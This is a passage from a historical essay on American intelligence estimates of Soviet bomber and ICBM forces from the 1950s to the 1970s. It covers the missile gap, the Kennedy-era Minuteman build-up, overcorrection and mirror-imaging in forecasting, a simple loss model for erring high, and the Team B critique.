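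American analysts also changed how they forecast. In 1960 they had estimated what a factory might produce and compared it with what they thought Soviet leaders needed. In September 1961 they started from launch complexes that they had seen or had good reason to expect. For the low forecast they assumed six complexes under construction and two more begun by the end of the year. At eight launchers each, these would add 64 to the ten launchers they thought already existed, for a total of 74. For the high forecast they assumed twelve complexes and 25 existing launchers, for a total of 121. They rounded these totals to 75 and 125 launchers for mid-1963.

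The forecast was good. By October 1963 the Soviet Union had about 105 to 120 launchers, not counting those at Tyuratam. The agencies refused to give any number for later years. They thought the Soviet Union could build 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963, but only after starting a large construction programme, which they expected to detect.

The new evidence led the agencies to revise their views of what the Soviet Union had built and of its plans for one model of missile. But they still wrote that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable.

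### The Air Force dissents again

The head of Air Force intelligence did not accept the September figures. He estimated that the Soviet Union had about 50 working launchers in mid-1961, and expected it to have about 100 a year later and 250 by mid-1963. He argued that the first Soviet ICBM, the R-7, had been available early and had performed well in tests, so the Soviet Union must have deployed it in substantial numbers. He expected R-7 deployment to continue until the new missile was ready. He also considered the existing force a serious threat to SAC.

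The Air Force was right that the R-7 flew well, but the photographs had cast doubt on its other premise, that a government will deploy a missile in quantity once the missile works. If the R-7 sites had eight launchers each, a force of 50 would have required about five sites besides Plesetsk. With half of the likely land photographed, the chance that all five lay in the other half was about 1 in 32. If the sites were smaller, there would have been more of them, and the chance of missing them all would have been even lower.

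The Air Force had nevertheless lowered its estimate sharply. In August 1960 it had forecast 200 launchers for mid-1961, four times the number it now claimed. Garthoff reports that its long-range forecast in June 1961 was for as many as 1,450 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union did not reach until 1971.

Later satellites removed most of the remaining doubt. By March 1964, according to Greer's history, Corona had photographed 23 of the 25 ICBM complexes that then existed, and three months later it had photographed all of them. In 1968 analysts could state flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year. Their search now covered the whole country repeatedly, so they could treat finding no new complexes as proof that there were none.

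### McNamara's briefing

The public heard that the missile gap might not exist long before the agencies agreed on this. On 6 February 1961, Robert McNamara, secretary of defense for less than three weeks, invited reporters to his office for a background briefing, which meant they could use what he said but not name him. According to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*, he explained that counting missiles was a poor way to compare the two sides' strength, and that what mattered was avoiding a "destruction gap". He added that the Soviet Union probably had no more ICBMs than the United States at the time, but did not deny that it might move ahead over the next three years.

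The next morning's newspapers reported that there was no missile gap. Reeves describes Kennedy reading the *New York Times* in bed and telephoning McNamara in a fury. The president's press secretary, Pierre Salinger, called the stories "absolutely wrong". Republicans were delighted. According to *Time*, their party newspaper called the missile gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign".

At a news conference on 8 February, Kennedy said it would be "premature" to say whether a gap existed, because the Defense Department had not finished its study of American strategic forces (*The President's News Conference*, 1961). He also spoke as if McNamara's briefing might not have taken place, although he had discussed the newspaper reports with McNamara the day before.

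Kennedy had an obvious political reason to avoid the question, and his remark about the briefing was evasive. But his main point was defensible. The official forecast in February was still the one from 1960, which implied a large Soviet lead by the summer, and only two Corona missions had succeeded.

Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, remembered more certainty. He told the broadcaster WGBH that he and McNamara had concluded by February or March 1961 that the idea of a missile gap was "a hundred and 80 degrees off" and that the United States was ahead. They may well have concluded this about nuclear forces as a whole, since the United States had far more bombers and was deploying missile submarines. McNamara's remark in February was correct, but the intelligence on Soviet ICBMs did not support such a firm judgment until September.

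### Gilpatric's speech

By September 1961 the American government had a practical reason to publish what it knew. Khrushchev was threatening to sign a treaty with East Germany that would end Western rights of access to Berlin, and in August the East German government closed the border through the city. Cabell advised the White House that Khrushchev was conducting foreign policy from a weaker position than he wanted others to believe.

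The new estimate was secret, but the press obtained it within days. On 25 September Joseph Alsop, the columnist whose tables had helped spread fear of a gap, reported that the government had cut its estimate of Soviet ICBMs to fewer than 50.

Gilpatric made the official announcement on 21 October, in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. He gave no figure for Soviet missiles. In the excerpts printed as Time's *Our Real Strength*, he listed American forces instead, including 600 heavy bombers, many more medium bombers that could refuel in the air, and tens of thousands of aircraft and missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons. He said that the American force that survived a surprise attack would be at least as destructive as the undamaged force the Soviet Union could attack with.

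Gilpatric was claiming that SAC would survive an attack, which was a stronger claim than saying the United States led in missiles. Kennedy had argued in 1958 that the balance depended on what each side could do after an attack, and the fear of a missile gap had always been a fear that SAC would not survive an attack.

In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), Gilpatric recalled that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had drafted parts of the speech, that Secretary of State Dean Rusk had made changes, and that Kennedy had read it in advance. He said it was meant to convince the Soviet Union that the United States would meet any threat to Berlin, and to persuade the European allies to build up their non-nuclear forces so that the alliance could respond to a small attack without nuclear war.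 He left for Europe immediately afterwards and found that the published figures made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier.

Gilpatric could not explain how the government knew. He came closest when he said, in a line quoted in Realtime1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman*, that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to accept Kremlin boasts at face value. The United States did not admit to using spy satellites until 1978, so his listeners had to take the end of the missile gap on trust, as they had the earlier claims that it existed.

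## What the overestimates cost

Garthoff points out that American estimators treated Soviet plans as fixed and almost never considered that Soviet leaders might change them in response to what the United States built. The estimators ignored this possibility when they assumed that an overestimate would at worst lead the United States to buy too much defence. The false gaps may therefore have harmed the United States beyond the money it spent on extra weapons.

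### American and Soviet forces

SAC had fewer than 20 B-52 heavy bombers at the end of 1955. By mid-1961 it had 555, plus 1,125 medium B-47s and 40 of the new B-58s. McNamara gave these figures in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, a September 1961 paper on the forces he wanted up to 1967. He put the Soviet heavy bomber force at about 150, including tankers. The United States had built about as many B-52s as the number of Bison bombers it had expected the Soviet Union to build.

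Most of this growth would have happened without the bomber gap. The Air Force had chosen the B-52 before any American saw a Bison, and Eisenhower had decided to rely on nuclear retaliation because it was cheaper than a large army. Under that policy the Air Force's budget rose from $11.5 billion in 1954 to $18.6 billion in 1960, according to *The End of Overkill* (Friedman, Preble and Fay, 2013), a Cato Institute paper that argues for a smaller arsenal. The clearest cost of the bomber gap was the roughly $900 million that Congress added in 1956.

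The missile forces grew later and faster. The first Atlas was ready in September 1959, and the United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap, according to the Arms Control Association. In the table, the American figures for 1963 and 1965 come from McNamara's plans of September 1961.

| Middle of year | American bombers | American ICBMs | Polaris missiles | Soviet ICBM launchers |
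|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1,720 | 42 | 80 | 4 |
| 1963 | 1,295 | 363 | 144 | 105–120 (October) |
| 1965 | 935 | 999 | 480 | 209 |

The Air Force retired its Atlas missiles sooner than McNamara had planned. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman and 54 Titan missiles in silos and 656 Polaris missiles on 41 submarines.

Eisenhower left office with goals of 540 Minutemen by mid-1964 and 19 Polaris submarines, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*. The final force had 460 more Minutemen and 22 more submarines. McNamara's paper implies five-year costs of about $5.5 million for each Minuteman in a silo and $230 million for each submarine. At those prices, the extra missiles and submarines come to about $7.6 billion, or a little over two months of the defence budget.

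That is only a rough measure of what the missile gap cost. It may be too high, because Eisenhower's goals were for an earlier date and another president might also have exceeded them. But fear of a gap had already increased spending on Polaris under Eisenhower, so the measure could instead be too low.

### Why 1,000 Minutemen?

Kennedy's administration first enlarged the missile programme in February and March 1961, when the official forecast still implied a large Soviet lead. McNamara asked for $2 billion more for defence, over half of it for strategic forces and air defence. He brought forward five Polaris submarines and paid for factories that could double Minuteman production.

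McNamara justified these increases by his worry that SAC's bombers stood on only about 60 bases, all of them unprotected. The missile gap could also explain the increases, but in his review of the budget, published by the Office of the Historian, he wrote that deterrence did not depend on comparing numbers of missiles "except in a most indirect way".

By the time McNamara settled the larger numbers that autumn, the missile gap had disappeared. His September paper estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 to 50 launchers, and the new NIE's estimate was even lower. He still recommended 1,000 Minutemen and 41 submarines.

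In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), a detailed study of these decisions, Desmond Ball disputes the official justification for the build-up. He attributes the build-up to the programmes Kennedy inherited, the political climate created by the missile gap, the limits of intelligence, and bargaining within the defence establishment. Officials who took part in the decision support much of this account.

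Carl Kaysen, later deputy to national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, and Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, checked McNamara's figures together. Kaysen said in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that they had judged the numbers to be at least twice as high as they should have been. They thought 500 or 600 Minutemen and between half and two-thirds of the submarines would be enough, which would have been close to Eisenhower's goals.

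Additional weapons bring diminishing returns because the first ones destroy the largest cities. Kaysen explained that at some point 10 per cent more weapons might add only 1 per cent more damage. McNamara used this argument against the services. In the middle case of his calculations for 1965, the force he proposed would destroy 80 per cent of the industry in large Soviet cities after a Soviet attack, and so would the larger force that the services wanted.

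The same argument worked against McNamara. In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, Taylor pointed out that the analysis suggested a smaller force would do as well. He reported that most of the advisers who had reviewed the plan thought it exceeded what they could justify "on purely military grounds", particularly after the new intelligence estimates.

McNamara also wanted to be able to attack Soviet missiles, so the force he needed depended on how many he expected the Soviet Union to have. His target list for mid-1965 included at least 100 unprotected ICBM sites with two missiles each and 200 protected sites with one each, for a total of at least 400 missiles. The Soviet Union had 209 launchers that year. Although the agencies had corrected their estimate of current Soviet forces, American planners were still preparing for a future force about twice as large as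 the one the Soviet Union built.

Kaysen thought the rest was explained by politics, including Kennedy's campaign, the claims of Democrats in Congress, and the Air Force's refusal to accept the lower estimates. At the JFK Library panel, Tim Naftali said that Kennedy had asked McNamara why they had to buy so many missiles. The answer, he said, was that nobody wanted to risk a new Soviet programme leaving the United States behind four years later.

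McNamara said much the same in a public speech in 1967, when he called the build-up a "hedge" against a large Soviet force (Kahan and Long, 1972, *The Cuban Missile Crisis*). He conceded that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had accurate information about Soviet plans.

McNamara needed a hedge less than this suggests, because he had already bought factory capacity that could serve as one. He said in his September paper that the United States could make more than 60 Minutemen a month, and that an additional missile would take about 26 months from order to silo. He was confident that the United States would detect a much larger Soviet force in time to respond.

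There is good evidence that McNamara bargained with the services. For the 1963 budget, the Air Force wanted 600 more Minutemen, the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed on 300 and McNamara proposed 100. In *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*, LeMay wanted money for parts that took a long time to make, so that the services could still reach their higher goals later. After the chiefs objected to losing the B-47s so quickly, McNamara kept five wings of them longer.

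But he refused most of what the services asked for. Their plans would have given the United States 3,569 long-range missiles in 1967, compared with 1,887 under his, and cost about $10 billion more over five years. Bargaining is therefore a better explanation for why he did not go lower than for the exact number he chose.

The evidence about campaign promises is weaker. Kaysen was recalling an argument he had lost 25 years earlier. Taylor's memorandum, written at the time, confirms that the advisers thought the force was too large, but the only political factor Taylor mentioned was a widespread public belief that security required ever more missiles and aircraft. The missile gap had certainly strengthened that belief, but nobody can say how many of the 1,000 Minutemen were built because of it.

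The preference for erring high also continued after the gap ended. Smith wrote in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 2* that force planning was "not a science" and that any error "must be on the conservative side".

### Was the insurance worth having?

SAC's bases were vulnerable whether or not there was a missile gap. McNamara argued that the United States could have three times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union and still be unsafe if its missiles were unprotected and close together. By 1965 the Soviet Union had enough launchers to aim three missiles at each of 60 bomber bases. If each missile had an even chance of destroying its target, only seven or eight bases would survive. Even with perfect intelligence, the United States would have needed to protect its forces by the mid-1960s.

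This is a strong defence of silos, submarines and dispersal, though a weaker one of the alert. The alert helped bombers escape, but McNamara warned in February 1961 that forces which depended on quick decisions made it more likely that a false alarm would lead to war.

The argument also does little to justify the size of the force. Five hundred Minutemen in separate silos would already have outnumbered the Soviet launchers of 1965 by more than two to one. And some of the spending proposed to make SAC less vulnerable would not have helped much. Friedman and his co-authors write that SAC resisted sheltering its bombers and preferred to buy more.

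The Naval History and Heritage Command credits American nuclear superiority with the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. Superiority may have helped, but the extra missiles Kennedy ordered cannot have contributed much. By McNamara's figures, the United States expected to have 222 long-range missiles in mid-1962, all from programmes Eisenhower had started. The first Minuteman missiles became ready only during the crisis.

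### Khrushchev and Cuba

In late 1959, according to Naftali, Khrushchev decided that the Soviet Union was spending too much on its armed forces. He invested in missiles that would take years to develop, and bluffed in the meantime. He did not understand that the bluff encouraged the Americans to build more.

Gilpatric's speech in October 1961 publicly ended the bluff. The Kennedy brothers had a private channel to Khrushchev, but Naftali found no sign that anyone in the administration suggested using it to tell him what they knew.

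Khrushchev now had a handful of ICBMs that the Americans could count and locate. The Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, accused the United States of preparing a surprise nuclear attack. This was not American policy, but some officials had considered how such an attack might work. In 1994, The American Prospect published a record of a July 1961 National Security Council meeting and concluded that some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently expected the United States to have a missile lead by late 1963 that might be large enough for a successful first strike.

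During the Berlin crisis, Kaysen and Harry Rowen of the Defense Department sketched a smaller attack on Soviet bomber bases and missile sites. Kaysen said the low count of Soviet ICBMs was one reason the plan seemed worth examining, but he and Rowen were not very confident in it and did not recommend using it. McNamara rejected building a force to disarm the Soviet Union because he thought disarming it was almost certainly impossible and trying might provoke an arms race.

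Kahan and Long argue that Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba mainly to correct this imbalance. A crash programme of ICBMs would have been slow and very expensive, but the Soviet Union already had many medium-range missiles that could reach the United States from Cuba. The deployment would have about doubled the number of warheads that Soviet ballistic missiles could deliver to the United States.

Kahan and Long list other motives. Khrushchev may have wanted to answer the American missiles in Turkey, strengthen his hand over Berlin or restore his standing at home. He said he was protecting Cuba from invasion, and he had reason to expect one after the CIA's failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. In his memoirs he gave both the defence of Cuba and the balance of power as reasons.

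Kahan and Long wrote decades before historians could read the records of the Presidium, the Soviet leadership's inner council. Naftali, who has used them, says Khrushchev told his colleagues that the Americans would now play the same game of strength he had been playing. Khrushchev responded by increasing pressure on the United States around the world, and Naftali believes the Cuban missile crisis was the result.

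There is strong evidence that Khrushchev felt exposed, and this probably contributed to his decision on Cuba. It is much less certain that he would have decided differently without the false gap. Even if American estimates had been right from the start, the Soviet Union would have been far behind and Khrushchev would still have had an ally to protect. The gap mattered mostly because American belief in it first rewarded his bluff and then made the bluff's exposure a public humiliation.

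### The later Soviet build-up

After 1965 the Soviet ICBM force grew quickly with a third generation of missiles, and by 1971 it was well above the American total of 1,054. If the United States provoked this growth by building too much, the weapons it built to guard against a larger Soviet force helped to bring that force about.

In November 1961 Taylor told Kennedy that building a larger force than the United States needed to retaliate against cities might lead the Soviet Union into a major increase "which they otherwise might not do", though he thought the question hard to analyse with any confidence. McNamara said in a 1967 speech that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one.

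The timing of the Soviet missile buildup is consistent with a response to the American one, since new missiles take several years to design and deploy, but it fits other explanations equally well. Soviet leaders had backed down over Cuba in 1962, and in October 1964 they replaced Khrushchev with men more willing to spend money on the armed forces. Khrushchev had also chosen to rely on missiles before Kennedy took office. At the JFK Library panel, Fred Kaplan said that the 1,000 American ICBMs may have spurred the Soviet Union to match them, but acknowledged that others think it would have done so anyway.

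Soviet leaders would almost certainly have built several hundred ICBMs in any case, because they needed a force that could survive an American attack. The American build-up more plausibly affected how many more they built. Only part of that build-up came from the false gap, since Eisenhower's goals alone would have given the United States more than 800 Minuteman and Polaris missiles.

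## Were the gaps overcorrections?

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, years before American analysts thought it probable. Within a year, the analysts estimated that it had 25 usable bombs when it had none. The bomber gap and the missile gap may have begun the same way, with analysts who were surprised by Soviet achievements and then overestimated Soviet forces by trying too hard not to underestimate them again.

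Research on how officials learn makes overcorrection plausible. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people learn most from dramatic events they lived through that affected them or their country. They remember how an event turned out and pay less attention to why. An analyst embarrassed by a low estimate may conclude that low estimates are dangerous, even if that one was reasonable given the evidence at the time.

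In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) doubts that organisational reform can prevent such failures. He argues that reforms fade and that the usual remedies, including worst-case analysis, often create new problems as they solve old ones. One case he cites involved underestimating a threat, the opposite of the missile gap. Israel's military command rated the chance of an Arab attack higher in May 1973 than it did that October. When no attack came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility in arguments with intelligence officers. In October he was right about the danger, but he could not persuade his colleagues before Egypt and Syria attacked.

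Some surprise comes before almost any wrong estimate, so it is easy to explain an error as an overcorrection and hard to disprove that explanation. The gaps count as overcorrections only if the Soviet Union first did something that earlier estimates had put much later or left out. The estimates must then have risen soon afterwards, by more than the new evidence justified. The agencies that the event embarrassed most should also have raised their estimates most. Without that last condition, overcorrection would be hard to tell apart from ordinary ignorance, which affects every agency.

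### The jump after Sputnik

The best evidence for overcorrection is the forecast date of the first Soviet ICBMs, which the agencies made about two years earlier within ten weeks of Sputnik. Garthoff shows that since October 1954 the agencies had consistently expected the first small force in 1960 or 1961. He calls the change a "somewhat panicked reaction" to the satellite and the first ICBM test.

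The flights justified some change to the estimate, because they proved that Soviet engineers had a working rocket of the necessary size. But the agencies' old date for a first force, as they defined it, was nearly right, and their new date was at least two years too early.

It is less clear that the estimators were surprised, since they had predicted a Soviet satellite for about that time. Howard Stoertz, the Soviet specialist on Sherman Kent's staff, explained their reaction in a 1986 interview (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986*). The United States kept its satellite and missile programmes largely separate, but the Soviet Union had launched its satellites with its ICBM. These launches and the run of missile tests persuaded the estimators that the Soviet programme had "greater depth and vigor" than they had thought.

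The new date was therefore an overcorrection in that it went beyond the evidence, though there had been no real error to correct. Much of the public believed the CIA had failed, and this belief may have affected the analysts almost as much as a real failure would have.

The forecast of how fast the missile force would grow fits the overcorrection theory much less well. In March 1957 the agencies sketched a Soviet programme that grew from 100 ICBMs at the end of 1960 to 500 two years later. In December they expected 500 within two or three years of the first ten. Sputnik led them to move the starting date forward, but they hardly changed the pace they assumed for the build-up.

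Comparing the forecasts for mid-1961 shows roughly how much of the error Sputnik could explain. The March programme, which the agencies drew up before the satellite and the first ICBM test, implied about 200 missiles by then. The middle of the December forecast was 500, and Sputnik could account for that increase. But by February 1960, before Kennedy and Nixon campaigned, the agencies had lowered their estimate to between 140 and 200 missiles on launchers. This was still at least 35 times too high, and about as large as the March figure.

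The agencies had called the March programme feasible, not likely, so Sputnik may also have led them to expect what they had only thought possible. But some officers already expected a severe missile threat. In the chapter reprinted by Bird and Bird, Kaplan describes a report that a special Air Force panel gave to the chief of staff on 30 September 1957, four days before Sputnik. The panel identified the destruction of American nuclear forces as the Soviet Union's first objective and predicted that by 1963 an attack with three missiles aimed at each SAC air base and missile site might leave Soviet leaders with "very little risk" of major retaliation.

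### Bombers, and the agencies that estimated low

Analysts also got the bomber forecasts wrong without having made a comparable error earlier. The Bison surprised them, but their 1954 forecast of about 100 jet heavy bombers was close to the number the Soviet Union eventually built. They then replaced it with a forecast several times too high. Their highest forecast of tanker aircraft even came before the Moscow air show.

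The agencies underestimated Soviet medium bombers. According to Garthoff, by 1960 the Soviet Union had more than twice the 700 they had expected. If the shock of 1949 was still affecting analysts six or eight years later, they should have been wary of underestimating any aircraft that could carry an atomic bomb.

The agencies' disagreements don't fit the theory either. All of them saw Sputnik and raised their estimates together, and Stoertz remembered that they were "pretty much all on board" with the missile forecasts until about the end of 1959. When the agencies later lowered their estimates, the Army and Navy cut theirs the most and the Air Force the least, but there is no sign that Sputnik had embarrassed the Air Force more than the others.

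The record of naval intelligence shows why it is hard to judge forecasters by their results. The Navy had long doubted the Soviet bomb of 1949. In August 1951 its director of intelligence dissented from a cautious estimate, saying that the Soviet Union was unlikely to choose a general war in 1952, and he was right. In 1960 the Navy's missile estimate was closer to the truth than the CIA's or the Air Force's. But a forecaster who habitually estimates low will do well whenever the truth is low, so the Navy's success with missiles is weak evidence of good judgment.

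### Rival explanations

The missile gap depended on a lack of evidence, and it collapsed within months once satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union. But that lack alone does not explain why the agencies overestimated the heavy bombers, tankers and ICBMs that could threaten the United States while underestimating the medium bombers and shorter-range missiles that threatened its allies.

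The agencies repeatedly underestimated the Soviet force of shorter-range missiles. In February 1960 they thought the Soviet Union needed 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles and would stop there. They raised the expected final total to 275–300 in June 1961, 350–450 that September, 550–650 in July 1962 and 700–750 in March 1963. The Soviet Union eventually deployed 709.

Garthoff blames a mistaken idea of what Soviet leaders wanted. American planners cared most about the intercontinental balance and assumed that Soviet planners did too. In 1963 the estimators admitted "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" for building so many weapons for use in Europe and Asia, and suggested that Soviet strategic thinking was behind the times. But American nuclear forces and American allies were close to Soviet borders, so Soviet leaders had an obvious reason to aim weapons at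 them.

This is an example of mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival sees the world as one does. Mirror-imaging explains more of the record than any surprise does. An analyst who thought that Soviet leaders wanted above all to strike the United States would overestimate their heavy bombers, tankers and ICBMs and underestimate their weapons for Europe. That belief predated Sputnik and was shared by people who agreed on little else. Kaplan writes that even the CIA economists who disproved the bomber forecast did not doubt in 1957 that "the Reds were out to clobber America."

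The military services' budget interests explain the later disagreements better than the original error. They cannot explain why State Department intelligence produced estimates nearly as high as the Air Force's, since the State Department had no missile program to fund. Stoertz, who knew many of the officers, rejected the charge that they shaped estimates to suit their budgets. He said an officer from SAC had a professional conviction that any great power would sensibly build a large intercontinental force.

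Stoertz may have been generous to his former colleagues, though he did say that the Air Force held on to its figures too long. Betts, commenting on Garthoff's history, distinguishes between deliberately changing a conclusion to please policymakers, which he thinks was rare, and slanting it through unnoticed assumptions. The Air Force's behaviour looks more like the second, since a career in SAC would give an officer both a budget to defend and a sincere belief in long-range bombing.

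Deception played a smaller part. Stoertz thought that Khrushchev's boasts had "deceived us somewhat", but the agencies had already forecast 500 missiles when Khrushchev announced serial production.

Overcorrection explains an error of about two years in a date and a temporary rise in the number of missiles. Most of the overestimate came from analysts' beliefs about Soviet aims, which they had too little evidence to check. After 1957 they made nearly the opposite mistake by keeping their estimates much too high for three years after the low count of missile tests had cast doubt on them.

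That slowness fits another of Jervis's arguments, that people tend to interpret new information in line with what they already believe. It also illustrates a point that Wirtz (2024) takes from Betts in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, that accurate signals are already somewhere in the system before any major intelligence failure. The CIA's accurate test count was such a signal.

### When it pays to overestimate

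American estimators also deliberately erred on the high side because they feared an underestimate more than an overestimate. Betts repeats a story about an official at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950 who rejected his colleagues' predictions of war every year. He was "only wrong twice", an excellent rate of accuracy, but his two errors were failing to predict the world wars.

A simple model makes the argument for erring high exact. Suppose an analyst must give a single figure, *q*, for the number of Soviet missiles. Overestimating does one unit of harm per missile, and underestimating does *k* units per missile. Raising *q* by one missile therefore prevents *k* units of harm if the true force is larger than *q* and adds one unit if it is not.

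Let *F*(*q*) be the probability that the true force is no larger than *q*. The analyst should raise the figure as long as *k*(1 − *F*(*q*)) is greater than *F*(*q*), or equivalently, as long as *F*(*q*) is less than *k*/(*k* + 1). The analyst should stop at the first figure where *F*(*q*) reaches *k*/(*k* + 1), which statisticians call the *k*/(*k* + 1) quantile. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, *k* is 1 and the best figure is the median. If underestimating is four times as harmful, *k* is 4 and the best figure is the one that the true force has an 80 per cent chance of not exceeding.

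The table applies this to an invented set of beliefs about the Soviet force. The last two columns give the average loss from choosing each figure as the estimate.

| Missiles | Probability | Chance of this many or fewer | Average cost, *k* = 1 | Average cost, *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 105.5 | 422 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 89.5 | 322 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 94.5 | 259.5 |
| 200 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 144.5 | 234.5 |
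| 500 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 384.5 | 384.5 |

If errors in either direction are equally bad, the best estimate is 50, and with *k* at 4 it is 200. Two analysts could therefore agree about the evidence and still give estimates that differ by a factor of four. By coincidence, in August 1960 the Army and Navy forecast 50 for the following summer and the Air Force forecast 200. Their disagreement may have been partly about how bad each kind of error would be, although they argued as if it were only about Soviet missiles.

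An analyst who gives 200 in this example should expect to be too high three times out of four. A high estimate does not by itself prove bad reasoning, and this is the best defence of the missile forecasts, which the CIA has since called "reasonable, although erroneous". But the defence works only if readers know whether a figure is the most likely one or already includes a margin of safety. In February 1960 the agencies presented 140 to 200 missiles as the probable Soviet programme. Officials who took this as the most likely figure could add a second margin of safety when they planned American forces.

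Caution can justify a high first estimate, but it does not justify keeping the estimate high as contrary evidence accumulates. Suppose analysts then learn that the Soviet Union is testing its missile slowly. They judge that slow testing would be certain if the planned force were 10 missiles, 80 per cent likely if it were 50, and 40, 10 and 2 per cent likely for the three larger forces. Combined with the original probabilities, these figures give about an 84 per cent chance that the force will be 50 or smaller. An analyst who still thinks underestimating is four times as bad as overestimating should then cut the estimate from 200 to 50.

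The choice of *k* also needs justification. If an overestimate leads the United States to build weapons that provoke the Soviet Union into building more, the harm goes beyond the money spent, and *k* should be lower. Repeated false alarms also do harm, as Elazar found when his colleagues stopped listening.

Analysts can avoid much of the problem by giving probabilities and letting the officials who must pay for a safety margin choose it. They must still decide which possibility to present first. Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association notes that in 1999 the agencies gave both "could" and "most likely" projections of foreign missile threats, but led with what countries could do. One of the first judgments was that Iran could test an ICBM in the second half of the following decade, which it did not do.

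### Too low in the 1960s

By the autumn of 1961, American analysts knew they had greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force. If they tended to overcorrect, their next forecasts should have been too low, and Garthoff's figures show that they were too low for several years.

| Year of estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 in 1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 in mid-1970 | 1,371 |
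| 1965 | 500–800 in mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 in mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The timing of the later underestimates does not fit an overcorrection. The estimates of September 1961 and July 1962, made when the embarrassment was freshest, were still slightly too high. The long-range forecasts became too low only in 1963, when satellites were already giving the agencies an accurate count of the existing force. Those forecasts were right about the next year or two but wrong about missiles that the Soviet Union had not yet started to install.

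The analysts still made high estimates for some other Soviet weapons. In the late 1960s they wrote that the Soviet Union might deploy up to 7,000 launchers for missiles that could shoot down other missiles. A 1972 treaty, as amended by a 1974 protocol, limited each side to 100. They also repeatedly expected the Soviet Union to put several independently aimed warheads on its ICBMs earlier than it did.

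The agencies explained their low ICBM forecasts with another assumption about Soviet aims. In 1965 they wrote that Soviet leaders wanted "a satisfactory deterrent", for which a few hundred protected missiles would be enough. A year earlier all of them, including the Air Force, had agreed that the Soviet Union would not try to match the total number of American missiles and bombers. Garthoff finds this hard to understand. The United States also said it wanted a deterrent, and it was building 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

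Analysts may also have had less reason to err high. By the mid-1960s the United States had hundreds of missiles in silos and submarines, so underestimating the Soviet force by a few hundred missiles no longer put the whole American deterrent at risk, and *k* in the calculation above had fallen. None of the documents Garthoff cites gives this as a reason, but a lower *k* would produce lower estimates without any overcorrection.

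In 1964 the analysts kept the previous year's range of 400 to 700 but forecast it for a year later. They raised their forecasts every year from 1965 but caught up only at the end of the decade, partly by admitting how little they knew. In 1970 they projected several possible Soviet forces, ranging from 1,350 to 2,100 launchers. Garthoff complains that this range was too wide to be of much use, but it included the true figure.

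### Wohlstetter and Team B

Albert Wohlstetter, who had led RAND's study of SAC bases twenty years earlier, brought the low forecasts to public attention in 1974 with an article in *Foreign Policy*, "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" He compared official American forecasts since the early 1960s with the forces the Soviet Union later built, and found that the forecasts had usually been too low. He argued that this contradicted a popular theory of the arms race, in which American planners always exaggerated the Soviet threat, built too many weapons and provoked the Soviet Union into building more.

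Wohlstetter was right about the ICBM forecasts, but his comparison started in the early 1960s and so left out the missile gap. A count starting in 1955 would have shown large errors in both directions. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but thought it reasonable to believe in one because each country watched the other's weapons programmes so closely.

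Garthoff adds that counting launchers gave an incomplete picture of the balance. The Soviet Union added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers from 1968 to 1972, which many Americans called unprecedented, but the United States had added 1,060 in the previous five years. The United States then stopped adding launchers because it had begun to put several warheads on each missile. In 1980 it still had about 9,200 long-range warheads and bombs to the Soviet Union's 6,000.

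Wohlstetter's criticism encouraged officials who already distrusted the estimates. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, let panels of outsiders use the secret evidence to write alternatives to that year's NIE. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and came to be called Team B. Its members included Paul Nitze, who had helped write the Gaither report, and Daniel Graham, a retired general. Graham appears to be the Army officer of that name in the small group that found no operational Soviet ICBM site outside the test range in 1960. If so, at least one member of Team B had been sceptical of the missile gap.

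The U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976) charged that the estimates from 1962 to 1975 had consistently understated the Soviet threat. Like Wohlstetter, the panel started its review with estimates made after the missile gap. It mainly blamed mirror-imaging, arguing that American analysts saw nuclear war as mutual suicide and wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders did too. It also accused the estimators of relying too heavily on photographs and other technical data, judging each Soviet weapon in isolation, and playing down threats that might disturb arms control talks. Some members suspected civilian analysts of toning down military intelligence out of rivalry.

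Garthoff had blamed mirror-imaging for estimates of intercontinental weapons that were too high, and Team B blamed it for estimates that were too low. Mirror-imaging can explain either error unless the critic specifies which American idea the analysts were projecting onto the Soviet Union. In the 1960s, analysts would have made better forecasts by projecting American behaviour than by projecting American theory. An analyst who expected the Soviet Union to do what the United States had done would have predicted at least 1,000 ICBMs.

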